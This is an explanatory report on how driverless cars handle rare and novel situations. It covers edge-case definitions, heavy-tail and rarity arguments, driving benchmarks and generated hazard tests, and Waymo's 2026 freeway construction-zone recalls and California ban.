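# Autonomous vehicles in rare and novel situations: construction zones, disasters and reasoning from models

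## How driverless cars work and what counts as a rare situation

A driverless car carries passengers or goods with no human at the wheel. Its hardware and software, together called an automated driving system, do all the driving. Most driverless cars in public service are taxis, known as robotaxis, that the industry classifies as level 4. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) defines a level 4 system as one that needs no human intervention, but only within areas and conditions set beforehand.

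These systems learn largely from recordings of driving, which contain very little besides ordinary traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its cars in 2026 over problems with flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Engineers disagree about whether a car that reasons from causes and physics would handle such situations better, and about whether anyone could show that it would before it goes into service.

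### From sensors to steering

The traditional design is a pipeline of four modules for perception, prediction, planning and control (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*). Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead. The perception module turns camera images, radar echoes and laser distance measurements (lidar) into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. The prediction module estimates what each object might do next, for example an 80% chance that the pedestrian keeps crossing and a 20% chance that they turn back. The planning module scores possible paths for the car against those predictions, weighing collision risk, traffic law and progress, and selects the best. The control module converts that path into steering, braking and acceleration. The cycle repeats many times a second.

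Faults in different modules can look the same to a bystander. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo gave two possible reasons why its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The software might fail to recognise the zone, which is a perception error, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, which is a planning error that better cameras would not fix.

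Yu and colleagues see several weaknesses in the pipeline: information gets lost between modules, the software relies too heavily on prewritten rules, and it breaks down when a scene is ambiguous. For example, if the perception module passes on "stop sign, twelve metres" but leaves out the hand holding the sign, the planning module cannot recover that detail.

An end-to-end model replaces the pipeline with one network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned path. Tesla trains this kind of network on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Some private cars that still need a driver also use the approach. The Chinese company WeRide announced more than 100,000 deliveries of its end-to-end system in its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

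Joint training can preserve any detail that helps the final decision, so the hand on the sign is more likely to affect what the car does. But it also makes it harder for engineers to tell which step went wrong. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, speculates that end-to-end training produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering effort but makes unwanted behaviour laborious to remove.

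### How the software learns

In imitation learning, engineers collect recordings of human driving and adjust the network until its planned path is, on average, as close as possible to the path the human took in the same scene. They don't have to define good driving, but the network has no example to copy in situations unlike any in the recordings.

In reinforcement learning, the software practises driving, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes such as progress and a penalty for bad ones such as a collision. Over many attempts, it becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to a higher total. It can learn manoeuvres that no human in the recordings performed, and in a simulator it can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone.

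Developers often combine the two. The Chinese robotaxi company Pony AI told investors in *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) that pre-training builds basic driving skill and that only reinforcement learning can take the software beyond the limits of human driving data. It presented this as the way to solve safety in the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together happen often enough to matter. This approach depends heavily on the simulator. Baidu, which runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go, launched a simulator in November 2026 that it says generates up to 100,000 km of driving a day, about what one test car with a safety driver covers in three years. The figure does not show how many unfamiliar situations that driving includes.

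### Maps, limits and help from a distance

Russell Ong, of the data-labelling company iMerit, told Tech Brew that driving systems tend to rely on live sensors and high-definition maps, and that anything that confounds either one is a problem. Surveyors prepare these maps in advance, marking the positions of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. When a road crew shifts a lane overnight with cones, the map no longer matches what the sensors detect, and the software has to choose which to follow.

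Every driverless car also has an operating domain (the "operational design domain" in technical standards): the roads, speeds, weather and times in which it is approved to drive. Companies and regulators can change it quickly, which makes it the handiest tool when something goes wrong. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the department has no authority. Rides on surface streets continued as before.

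Such a change can serve as a recall remedy, which is how a maker corrects a safety defect reported to the federal regulator. Waymo's interim remedy for flooded roads was to tighten weather limits and update the map, neither of which improved the software's own ability to deal with water. NHTSA (2026) noted in a letter to the company that all affected cars had both measures by April 20, 2026.

When a driverless car cannot continue safely, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. This is simple on a quiet residential street, but on a freeway or in rising water, stopping may put the car and the people around it in more danger than continuing to move.

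The remaining support is remote assistance. When the software is unsure, staff at a distance answer queries from the car, typically about things like whether a traffic light is red, or suggest a path. Because of this support, Koopman regards today's robotaxi services as hybrids of computer and human driver, and argues that the staff carry real responsibility for safety even if company executives describe their advice as optional. How well remote assistance works depends heavily on whether the car requests help in time.

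Driverless fleets are still small compared with ordinary traffic. Waymo's recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Tesla had 1,507 vehicles registered for driverless use in Texas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though not all of them were necessarily carrying riders. Among the Chinese companies, Pony AI counted 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and WeRide more than 2,300 at the end of October; Apollo Go, the largest operator in China, drove about 34 million km in the third quarter, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026).

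### Four meanings of "edge case"

People in the industry call the situations that driverless cars handle poorly "edge cases". The term conflates four properties that can occur separately. A situation can be rare on the road, missing from the training data, new as a combination of familiar parts, or dangerous.

In everyday use, an edge case is a situation that is rare on the road. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street carrying a disco ball. By this definition, Waymo's trouble with school buses is not an edge case, because school buses are common.

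Something can be common on the road and still be missing from a company's training data. High-visibility vests are everywhere, but a company that keeps its test cars away from roadworks will collect few pictures of them. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had trained it on data without rain or construction zones.

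Koopman uses a simple plot to show two ways a situation can fall outside the training data. Each training example is a dot, and the dots form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. Point A lies between the clusters and might represent a damp road after rain, which a trained system could arbitrarily treat as fully dry or fully wet. Point B lies far from both clusters and might represent a frozen or flooded road. The system has no basis for responding to it, because nothing it learned applies there. Engineers call both points out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which they trained the system.

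Some gaps in the data are harder to spot. Oil or sand on a dry road makes it slippery. This is part of the ordinary dry-weather driving that the engineers meant to sample, but it happens so rarely that the sample missed it. Collecting data in new kinds of weather would not close this kind of gap.

A situation can also be new even when every part of it is familiar. Koopman gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The decisive difference is whether the pole is planted in the ground. Other clues may help, such as the person's clothing or a visible work zone, but the work zone could be out of sight round a corner. A company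 that checked its data for people, poles and stop signs would find plenty of each and could easily conclude that the data covered this situation.

Finally, the danger of a situation depends on the possible consequences of a mistake. The disco ball is unusual but mostly harmless. A closed lane with workers in it may occur nightly on some freeways, but a car that enters it at speed could kill someone. Koopman adds that a potentially severe event is a safety problem even if, by luck, nobody is hurt.

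Koopman's own definition uses one of the four properties, counting as an edge case anything under-represented in the training data or absent from it, however common it may be on the street. The definition is meant to take away a public-relations excuse, since a company cannot dismiss an incident as a freak event if it was rare only in the company's own data. It also makes the term relative to the car, so an edge case for one fleet may be routine for another.

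Koopman writes that, unless the equipment was defective, a car that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. He acknowledges in a note that some readers will object, and he traces their objections to the question of whether better training is possible. A more serious problem is that if every mistake proves there were too few training examples, no evidence could count against the claim that trained drivers fail where examples are scarce. Koopman also observes that adding training data sometimes fails to fix a fault, which suggests that a shortage of examples is not the only cause. Waymo's filing also supports this, since a badly ranked hazard could result from how engineers set the planner's priorities. The definition is useful for empirical work only if someone measures how well the data cover a situation before the car gets it wrong, for instance by counting similar examples.

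### The argument for reasoning from models

If gaps in the data are the problem, one response is to build a car that depends less on prior examples of a situation. The argument for this approach has four premises.

1. Rare situations together carry too much risk to ignore.
2. A driver trained on examples is unreliable where examples are missing.
3. A driver that reasons from causes and physics is reliable there.
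4. Developers can show that reliability before deployment.

Reasoning from causes requires a causal model, an explicit account of what causes what in a scene, which can be used to predict what would happen if something changed. Reasoning from physics requires a physical model, made up of equations for motion, friction, water or visibility that predict what the car and other objects can do. Koopman illustrates the appeal of such reasoning with an example from his own driving. He saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and could have driven between them. Something looked odd, so he slowed, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs only. He worked out that it was straining against a leash too thin to see. He could infer this without having seen similar scenes, because he knew that something must be holding up a dog leaning at that angle.

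The risk in premise 1 grows with the fleets. Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At the same mileage per car, that means five times as many encounters with rare situations. However, Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A good average could mean that rare situations add little harm overall, but it could also hide poor performance in them, because ordinary driving dominates the average.

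Olson defends the two middle premises together. He argues that trying to collect every case fails because new rare cases keep appearing, whereas a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons can reason through an unfamiliar situation. He expects a system that models how people and the world behave to need far less data than one that memorises cases. The teenager example shows that humans can reason this way. Koopman makes nearly the same comparison but concludes that machine learning has no common sense, so companies rely on remote staff for it. Pony AI's position challenges premise 2, since a simulator might generate the missing examples. Koopman expects artificially generated data to help but not to be enough.

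Much also depends on what "reasoning" means. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that end-to-end models give a vehicle more of it, which would put reasoning inside the trained driving model. Yu and colleagues want to place language models at the centre of the driving system, so that a ball rolling into the street prompts the car to slow for a child who may follow. They describe this as learned deliberation in language, and anything learned from examples may inherit the weakness in premise 2. Explicit causal models avoid that problem, and Yu and colleagues credit them with a sound theoretical basis for separating cause from correlation, but consider them hard to use at scale because traffic is immensely complex and many factors that influence it go unobserved.

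Premise 4 could fail even if the other three are true, because a car might handle rare situations well and its maker still be unable to prove it. Before Waymo's driverless cars return to California's freeways, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reported in mid-November that the department had given no timeline for deciding.

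## Why learning from examples is weak on rare events

A company that fixes each fault after its cars encounter it will make them safer, but how much safer depends on how many kinds of hazard cause accidents. Fixes soon cover the hazards if a few kinds keep recurring, but if there are a million kinds and each seldom recurs, the company can fix faults for years and barely change the accident rate.

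### The arithmetic of a heavy tail

Suppose a driverless car meets a hazard it cannot handle once every 10,000 miles. In a "short-list" world, these hazards are of 100 types, each occurring once per million miles. In a "long-list" world, they are of a million types, each occurring once per 10 billion miles. The company drives 10 million miles and then permanently fixes every type of hazard it has seen. Assuming that every fix works is generous, since Koopman points to a failed attempt to train Waymo's cars to handle school buses.

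A type of hazard that occurs p times per mile has about an e^(−pN) chance of not appearing in N miles. If every type that appears is then fixed, the expected rate of the remaining hazards is the sum of p × e^(−pN) over all types.

| | Short-list world | Long-list world |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Hazards met in 10 million miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Average sightings of each type | 10 | 0.001 |
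| Share of the risk that remains | about 0.005% | about 99.9% |
| Hazard rate after the fixes | one per 220 million miles | one per 10,010 miles |

The company drives the same amount and meets the same number of hazards in both worlds. In the long-list world, almost every hazard it meets is new to it, so 1,000 fixes deal with a thousandth of the list. Halving the risk there would take about 7 billion miles, or roughly 80 years of driving for the whole fleet at the pace 杨 reported for Apollo Go in the third quarter of 2026.

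In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Koopman imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and a company that tests it for a billion miles. If there were 100 types of surprise, the company would see each about ten times. If there were 100,000, it would see only 1% of them, and fixing those would increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million. He called this limit the heavy tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by test driving and fixing each failure.

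In statistics, a distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. In driving, the phrase means that hazards too rare to appear in the training data still carry a large share of the total risk. Real roads presumably have some common hazards and some very rare ones. If the k-th most common type occurs at a rate proportional to 1/k², for example, the risk from types not yet encountered falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the mileage, so halving it takes four times as many miles. If the rate is proportional to 1/k^1.1, halving it takes about 2,000 times as many.

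These calculations treat all hazards as equally harmful, which they are not. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million tickets will probably contain no grand prize, although that is the outcome people care about most. Liu and Feng (2022) note in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that a car as safe as a human driver would have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. A test of 10 million miles would most likely include none.

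### Which world driving resembles

Waymo has published the best figures on how much driving is unusual. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of its driving logs for difficult and uncommon scenes. Automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. (Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the rules page for a contest on the same data, gives a figure ten times lower, but the mileages support 0.03%.) At that rate, a taxi driving 150 miles a day would cover a mile of such driving about every three weeks, and a fleet of 4,000 nearly 200 miles a day.

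This supports half of premise 1, because a fleet encounters rare situations of one kind or another every day. It is weaker evidence about risk. The selected scenes include cable cars and overtaking on narrow roads, which a competent system may handle well. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) makes the general point that a rare case is not necessarily difficult, even for a network that never encountered it in development. The 0.03% figure also can't distinguish a short list from a long one, because both worlds have the same total by construction.

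Finding out whether rare events fall into a short or a long list of types requires counting the types. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of driving into classes and found three quarters of them in 15 of the 175 classes observed, with the rest forming a long tail. However, the drives were simulated and the researchers chose the features that defined the classes, so the count cannot reveal hazards nobody had thought of. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) uses the coupon collector's problem to calculate how large a dataset must be to contain, with a chosen confidence, every category above a chosen frequency. It gives no guarantee for categories below that frequency, and if the list is long, every category could be below it.

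A better test counts the hazards that a company has seen exactly once. In the 1950s the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a new type. The Good-Turing estimate, as it is now called, is the number of types seen once divided by the total number of observations. A company with a complete incident log could calculate it in an afternoon. After 10 million miles, the company would expect almost no hazards seen only once in the short-list world, and about 999 among its 1,000 sightings in the long-list world.

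Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, extend the idea so that a developer can check the estimate after every test and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the statistics. They tried the method on coding agents, not cars. They also show that the estimate has to come from the test data, because without assumptions about the tail, however long testing lasts, some distribution has a tail heavy enough to keep the probability of an unseen failure near its maximum.

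Their method depends on a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. One rule they suggest is to call a failure new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. Under this rule, the length of the list of hazards depends on the car as well as the road. If teaching a car to stop for a fallen ladder also teaches it to stop for a fallen sofa, those are one type of hazard. A system that generalises well could therefore have a short list on the same streets where a worse system has a long one.

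Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", and the later measurements have not settled whether the distribution is heavy-tailed. He now thinks the tail may be too heavy for companies ever to catch enough rare events, partly because the world keeps changing. This is an informed judgement based on decades of watching the industry rather than a measurement.

### The curse of rarity

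The company never sees most rare hazards. Liu and Feng, of the University of Michigan, argue that networks also struggle to learn from the rare events that are in the data, a problem they call the curse of rarity.

Training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to raise its average score, E[f_θ(x)], where x is a scene drawn at random from ordinary driving. At each step the software estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the average fastest. It takes n scenes, calculates a gradient Xᵢ for each, and averages them:

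μ₁ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ

This estimate is right on average but somewhat wrong for any particular sample. Its variance, which measures the size of those errors, is σ₁²/n, where σ₁² is the variance of the gradient from one scene.

Liu and Feng then divide all scenes into normal events, A, and critical events, B, which make up a small share ρ of the total. They assume that the gradients from normal events cancel out on average, so that only critical events contribute to the true gradient. That allows a different estimator, which sets the gradient of every normal scene to zero:

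μ₂ = (1/n) Σ Xᵢ · 1_B(xᵢ)

Here 1_B is 1 for a critical scene and 0 for a normal one. Liu and Feng prove that μ₂ has the same average as μ₁ and that its variance is no larger. If the squared size of the gradient is also independent of whether the scene is critical, the variance of μ₁ is at least 1/ρ times that of μ₂.

The single-scene variance of the second estimator is σ₂² = E[X²·1_B] − μ², where μ is the true gradient. By independence, the first term equals ρE[X²]. Since ρ is at most 1, σ₂² = ρE[X²] − μ² is at most ρ(E[X²] − μ²), which is ρσ₁².

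If one scene in a million is critical, learning from all scenes is at least a million times noisier than learning from critical scenes alone. Consider a network with one parameter, where each critical scene gives a gradient of +1 and each normal scene gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is one millionth. If the software averages all scenes, it needs about a trillion of them before its typical error is as small as the true gradient, but it needs only about a million if it sets the gradients from normal scenes to zero.

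But on average, only one scene in a million is critical. The better estimator removes noise but doesn't add examples. If the sample has no critical scenes, μ₂ is exactly zero and the network learns nothing from it, which is the situation in premise 2.

The factor of a million comes from the independence assumption, which requires gradients to be about as large in normal scenes as in critical ones. Liu and Feng defend this assumption mainly for the start of training, when the network's parameters are random and it does everything badly. Once the network has mastered ordinary driving, its gradients in normal scenes should shrink. If they shrink to a hundredth of the size of those in critical scenes, the factor falls from a million to about 100. If they shrink to a thousandth, it falls to about 2.

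This assumption is also in tension with the earlier one that normal scenes cancel out. At the start of training they don't cancel out, because the network is still learning from them how to stay in its lane. By the time they do, their gradients have probably become small. The two assumptions are most plausible at opposite ends of training, so the factor of 1/ρ is better read as a worst case than as a typical value. The weaker result, that normal scenes can only add noise once the network has nothing left to learn from them, still holds without independence.

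In 2022 Liu and Feng argued that the curse of rarity was why driverless cars were still well below human standards of safety. Waymo now claims far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so the curse has not prevented a good average safety record, at least for cars with detailed maps, a restricted operating domain and remote staff.

### Collecting and reusing rare scenes

The first remedy Liu and Feng propose is to train on critical events. Companies with large fleets are well placed to do this because they can search their logs for rare scenes, as Waymo did, or run new software in the background while a person drives and save the moments when the software would have acted differently from the driver. Liu and Feng attribute this second technique, called shadow mode, to Tesla, but found no published details of how it works.

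Engineers can then oversample, or show the network rare scenes far more often than they occur on the road. Raising critical scenes from one in a million to one in three cuts the theorem's penalty from a million to three. (Testers use a related method when they simulate rare events more often than they happen.) Oversampling is probably the best answer to the curse of rarity as Liu and Feng define it. It cannot help with the long list, though, because repeating the same ten recordings thousands of times adds no new examples.

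It is also hard to know what to search for. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, since the network needs near misses to learn how to avoid a crash, and that much of the recording before a crash may be ordinary. A search like Waymo's finds more examples of things that someone has already described. Waymo used written criteria, such as flooded roads, people in uniform directing traffic and cyclists losing control, and used Google's Gemini model to look for particular unusual objects.

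Xu and colleagues trained a model on their collection of rare scenes, and its score on an internal test of similar scenes rose from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. Adding more cameras helped about as much, raising the score to 7.30, and having the model generate several answers raised it to 7.39.

### More driving data and bigger models

Another hope is that larger models trained on more data will handle rare events better. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The models predicted how the car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. Their error fell as a power law of training compute, so each doubling of compute cut the error by about the same proportion. Performance also improved in closed-loop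 simulation, where the model's choices affect what happens next.

This is strong evidence that more data and computing improve driving in general, but much weaker evidence about situations absent from training, because average performance can improve while performance in the rarest cases stays the same. The models also received a simplified scene of road lines, traffic lights and the positions, speeds and sizes of road users. Those inputs don't include a hand holding a stop sign, so no amount of scaling on them would teach a model to notice one.

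For the same training compute, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best driving model, which means that driving favours more data over a larger model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because models need more examples to capture the less common kinds of driving, which would fit a long tail of rare situations. Their hypothesis would hold whether the number of those situations is moderately or extremely large.

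Pretraining on internet data can cover situations that are missing from driving logs. A vision-language-action model starts from a language model already trained on huge numbers of images and texts, which engineers then train to produce a planned path. Its driving data may include no flooded underpasses, but its pretraining data probably includes pictures of them and descriptions of what happens to cars in them.

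### Scores on rare scenes

WOD-E2E, the collection that Xu and colleagues mined, has become a standard test of these hopes. It contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, or about 22 hours, though the paper lists 12. Of the segments, 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for a test whose answers Waymo keeps hidden. A model receives the camera images up to a critical moment and plans the next five seconds of driving.

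Experts rated three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, deducting two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model's path earns the score of a rated path if the two are close enough. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, that means within 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres along the road after five seconds. Beyond that the score drops steeply, but never below 4.

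In 2025 the best system with a published report, Poutine, used a pretrained language model and scored 7.986. AutoVLA also used one but scored 7.556, barely ahead of a lightweight system without one (7.543). Waymo held no formal challenges in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open. By October 2026 the best published score was 8.135, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), with DriveMA-4B next at 8.079. *NativeDrive* (2026) reached 7.86, the highest among the methods it compared that did not use reinforcement learning.

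The top score thus rose by about 0.15 points in roughly a year, on a scale that effectively runs from 4 to 10. Because no scene can score below 4, the average can also hide serious failures. A model that matched a path rated 9 in 83% of scenes and turned the wrong way in the other 17% would score about 8.15, slightly above the current record. In the supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026), Waymo's researchers checked the ratings against simulation. The ratings and the simulator agreed on the best path 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the older measure, distance from the recorded path. The score is therefore a decent guide to which path is better, but it does not measure how often a car would crash.

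WOD-E2E measures how well models handle situations that are rare on the road but represented in their training data. The researchers used the same rules to find the training and test scenes, and sorted both into the same 11 categories. Some cities appear only in the test set, but the hazards there are not necessarily new. Even a perfect score would therefore not refute premise 2.

The record holder offers better evidence of generalisation. It is built on Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model from the chip company NVIDIA, which learned to drive on a different vehicle with different cameras from Waymo's. The researchers converted Waymo's images to suit the model and left its network unchanged. Before they added anything of their own, it scored 8.24 on 358 of Waymo's validation scenes. Skill at rare scenes can evidently carry over from one company's cars to another's. It is harder to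 say whether it carries over to unfamiliar hazards, because NVIDIA's driving data may well contain hazards similar to those in Waymo's scenes.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) tested several published models on a new set of rare scenes without training them on it. Models that reason in language did better than conventional end-to-end models, which scored 3.29 and 3.52 on average. Most averages were still between 3 and 5, the range for ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. Pretraining seems to help in unfamiliar scenes, but not enough to make a car dependable in them.

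### Generated scenes

If the logs lack a situation, engineers can try to create it. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stopped car into real driving scenes, in the vehicle's path and between half a second and two seconds ahead. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any difference between the plans for the original and edited scenes came from the object.

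Most of the six recent models they tested barely reacted. In the best case, Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, 62% of the planned paths were still unsafe. More training on ordinary driving made one model, ReCogDrive, react less. Over three stages of training, its score on a standard benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but the amount by which seeing a stopped car improved its safety fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.3. Part of that drop may be due to a change in the model's design after the first stage.

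Theodoridis and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning could teach ReCogDrive to brake. They had it propose 32 paths for each of 300 hazardous scenes. The method can learn only when the paths earn different rewards, which happened in just 26.3% of the scenes. It would have reinforced a safe path in only 1.3%. Pony AI argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond human driving data, but the software has to happen upon a good action before it can learn to repeat it. A company with better ways of finding such actions might get better results.

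Supplying the right answer worked much better. For 11,742 edited scenes, the researchers calculated a path that stopped the car one metre short of the object. The deceleration needed is v²/2d, where v is the car's speed and d is the distance available, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with 10 metres to stop must brake at 5 metres per second squared. They mixed in equal numbers of unedited scenes and scenes with the object off to one side. Without the second group, the model might have learned to brake at any sign of image editing, an example of causal confusion.

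Before the added training, seeing the hazard raised the model's share of safe paths by 0.5 percentage points. After only 276 training steps, it raised the share by 41.4 points, with almost no loss in ordinary driving. For animals, which were not in the added training scenes, the gain grew from 0.1 to 28.1 points. In 308 scenes with real stopped vehicles, where the researchers altered only the car's stated speed, the share of safe paths rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

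This is the best evidence against premise 2. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that rare situations may be endless but call for only a few responses, so a company could teach those responses directly and rely on the model to recognise when to use them. If so, one fix covers many rare situations. But the model still failed in almost half of the real scenes, and an animal standing in the road differs from a pedestrian standing there mainly in appearance.

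Theodoridis and colleagues took their pedestrians and cars from a small set of 3D models, 42 of people and seven of vehicles. A learned world model, which is a network trained on recordings to predict how a scene will unfold, often as video, could in principle produce far more variety. *CLAP* (2026) reports that one system, DriveVLA-W0, uses such a model to benefit more from additional data, but that current systems of this general kind degrade substantially on rare scenes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that generated futures may look plausible and still be wrong about what happens when the car does something different. A world model trained on logs without floods has no recorded basis for predicting when a car will stall or float, so its prediction may be a guess.

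Building a driving model on top of a video generator has not solved the problem either. Two of the six models in the *ReactBench-AD* tests had this design, and seeing a pedestrian improved their safety by at most about two percentage points.

Braking is also unusually easy to teach, because an equation gives the correct path. No comparable equation gives the right path past a worker holding a stop sign or out of an underpass filling with water. Engineers would have to decide what the car should do in those situations, and stopping in its lane could be wrong.

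## Construction zones and closed lanes

The right path through a work zone depends on what the road crew meant by its cones, signs and barriers, and no formula determines that. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026 and again in the autumn, even though the company knew about the hazard and had issued several rounds of fixes. These failures are more informative than a freak event would be, because roadworks are common and crews usually plan them in advance.

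### What changes when a crew closes a lane

On an ordinary freeway, the painted lines, the stored map and the surrounding traffic all indicate the same lanes, but roadworks make them conflict. Crews may paint new lines beside old ones that are still visible, and where they have ground the old paint away, the scar can shine like a painted line in low sun. As Infobae explains, the cameras and lidar also have to pick out displaced cones, temporary barriers and workers' gestures, and the software has to interpret them in context. Many closures last a single night, so a map updated to show one can be wrong by morning.

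Under the US *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the federal standard for road signs and markings, crews close a freeway lane with a taper, a long diagonal line of cones. For a 12-foot lane on a 65 mph road, the recommended taper is 12 × 65 = 780 feet long (about 240 metres), with cones up to 65 feet apart. Each cone stands only about a foot further into the lane than the one before, so the diagonal is visible only across several cones.

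Beyond the taper, where the cones run alongside the closed lane, the gaps between them can be 130 feet (about 40 metres, or eight car lengths). A human driver sees the row as a barrier, but software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle can steer through a gap without hitting a cone. The same row could also separate two open lanes, or stand on the shoulder until a truck collects it.

Remote workers have little time to help a car at highway speed. At 65 mph, a car travels 290 metres, more than the length of the taper, in the ten seconds a remote worker might take to understand the scene and reply. Infobae notes that remote assistance is not always enough for abrupt changes on fast roads. It also reports warnings from transport unions and road workers' associations, whose members rely on eye contact with drivers to prevent accidents.

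### Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo described the spring incidents in the report for recall 26E035, which it amended and filed again with NHTSA on July 2, 2026. One car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise the signs. The closures were planned, so information that could have kept the cars away existed before they set out. An internal committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its "awareness and response to freeway closures".

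On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked the closure and into lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride he took that month. He and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco when the car came to where several lanes merged and one had disappeared. He saw construction signs, lights and police ahead, and said the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

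Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. The recall covered all 3,871 cars that had the company's fifth-generation driving system and could use freeways without a human driver. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. These cars run the same software, whereas in a mechanical recall the share is often lower because only some of the parts are made with the fault.

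### The June remedy and eleven more entries

The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it detects that the car may be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance for a car that enters a zone.

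Slowing down protects the car only if it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the same perception error can cause it to enter a zone and keep it from slowing. Waymo does not specify in its filing what triggers the extra remote assistance. If the car has to request it, the same error could prevent the request, but staff who check the car's position against a list of closures could catch the error independently.

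Waymo began installing the software on June 16 and had it on every driverless car by June 29. The company began to resume freeway operations on June 25, according to the July filing. News reports give later dates. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* gives July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives July 29 for Phoenix, the first city. June 25 is the better date for the cars' return to freeways, since Waymo reported it as a past event on July 2. The July dates may refer to the return of ordinary passenger trips.

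About 14 weeks after that return, cars started entering closed lanes again. Rivers reports from the documents for the second recall, 26E086, that eight cars drove into closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a summary of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that the lanes were closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, and that a car could continue at high speed once inside.

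On November 6, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain to keep them away from freeway closures. On November 9, three more cars entered lanes that crews had marked off with cones. California imposed its freeway ban on November 11. The Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing the construction-zone incidents and a car that had tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280.

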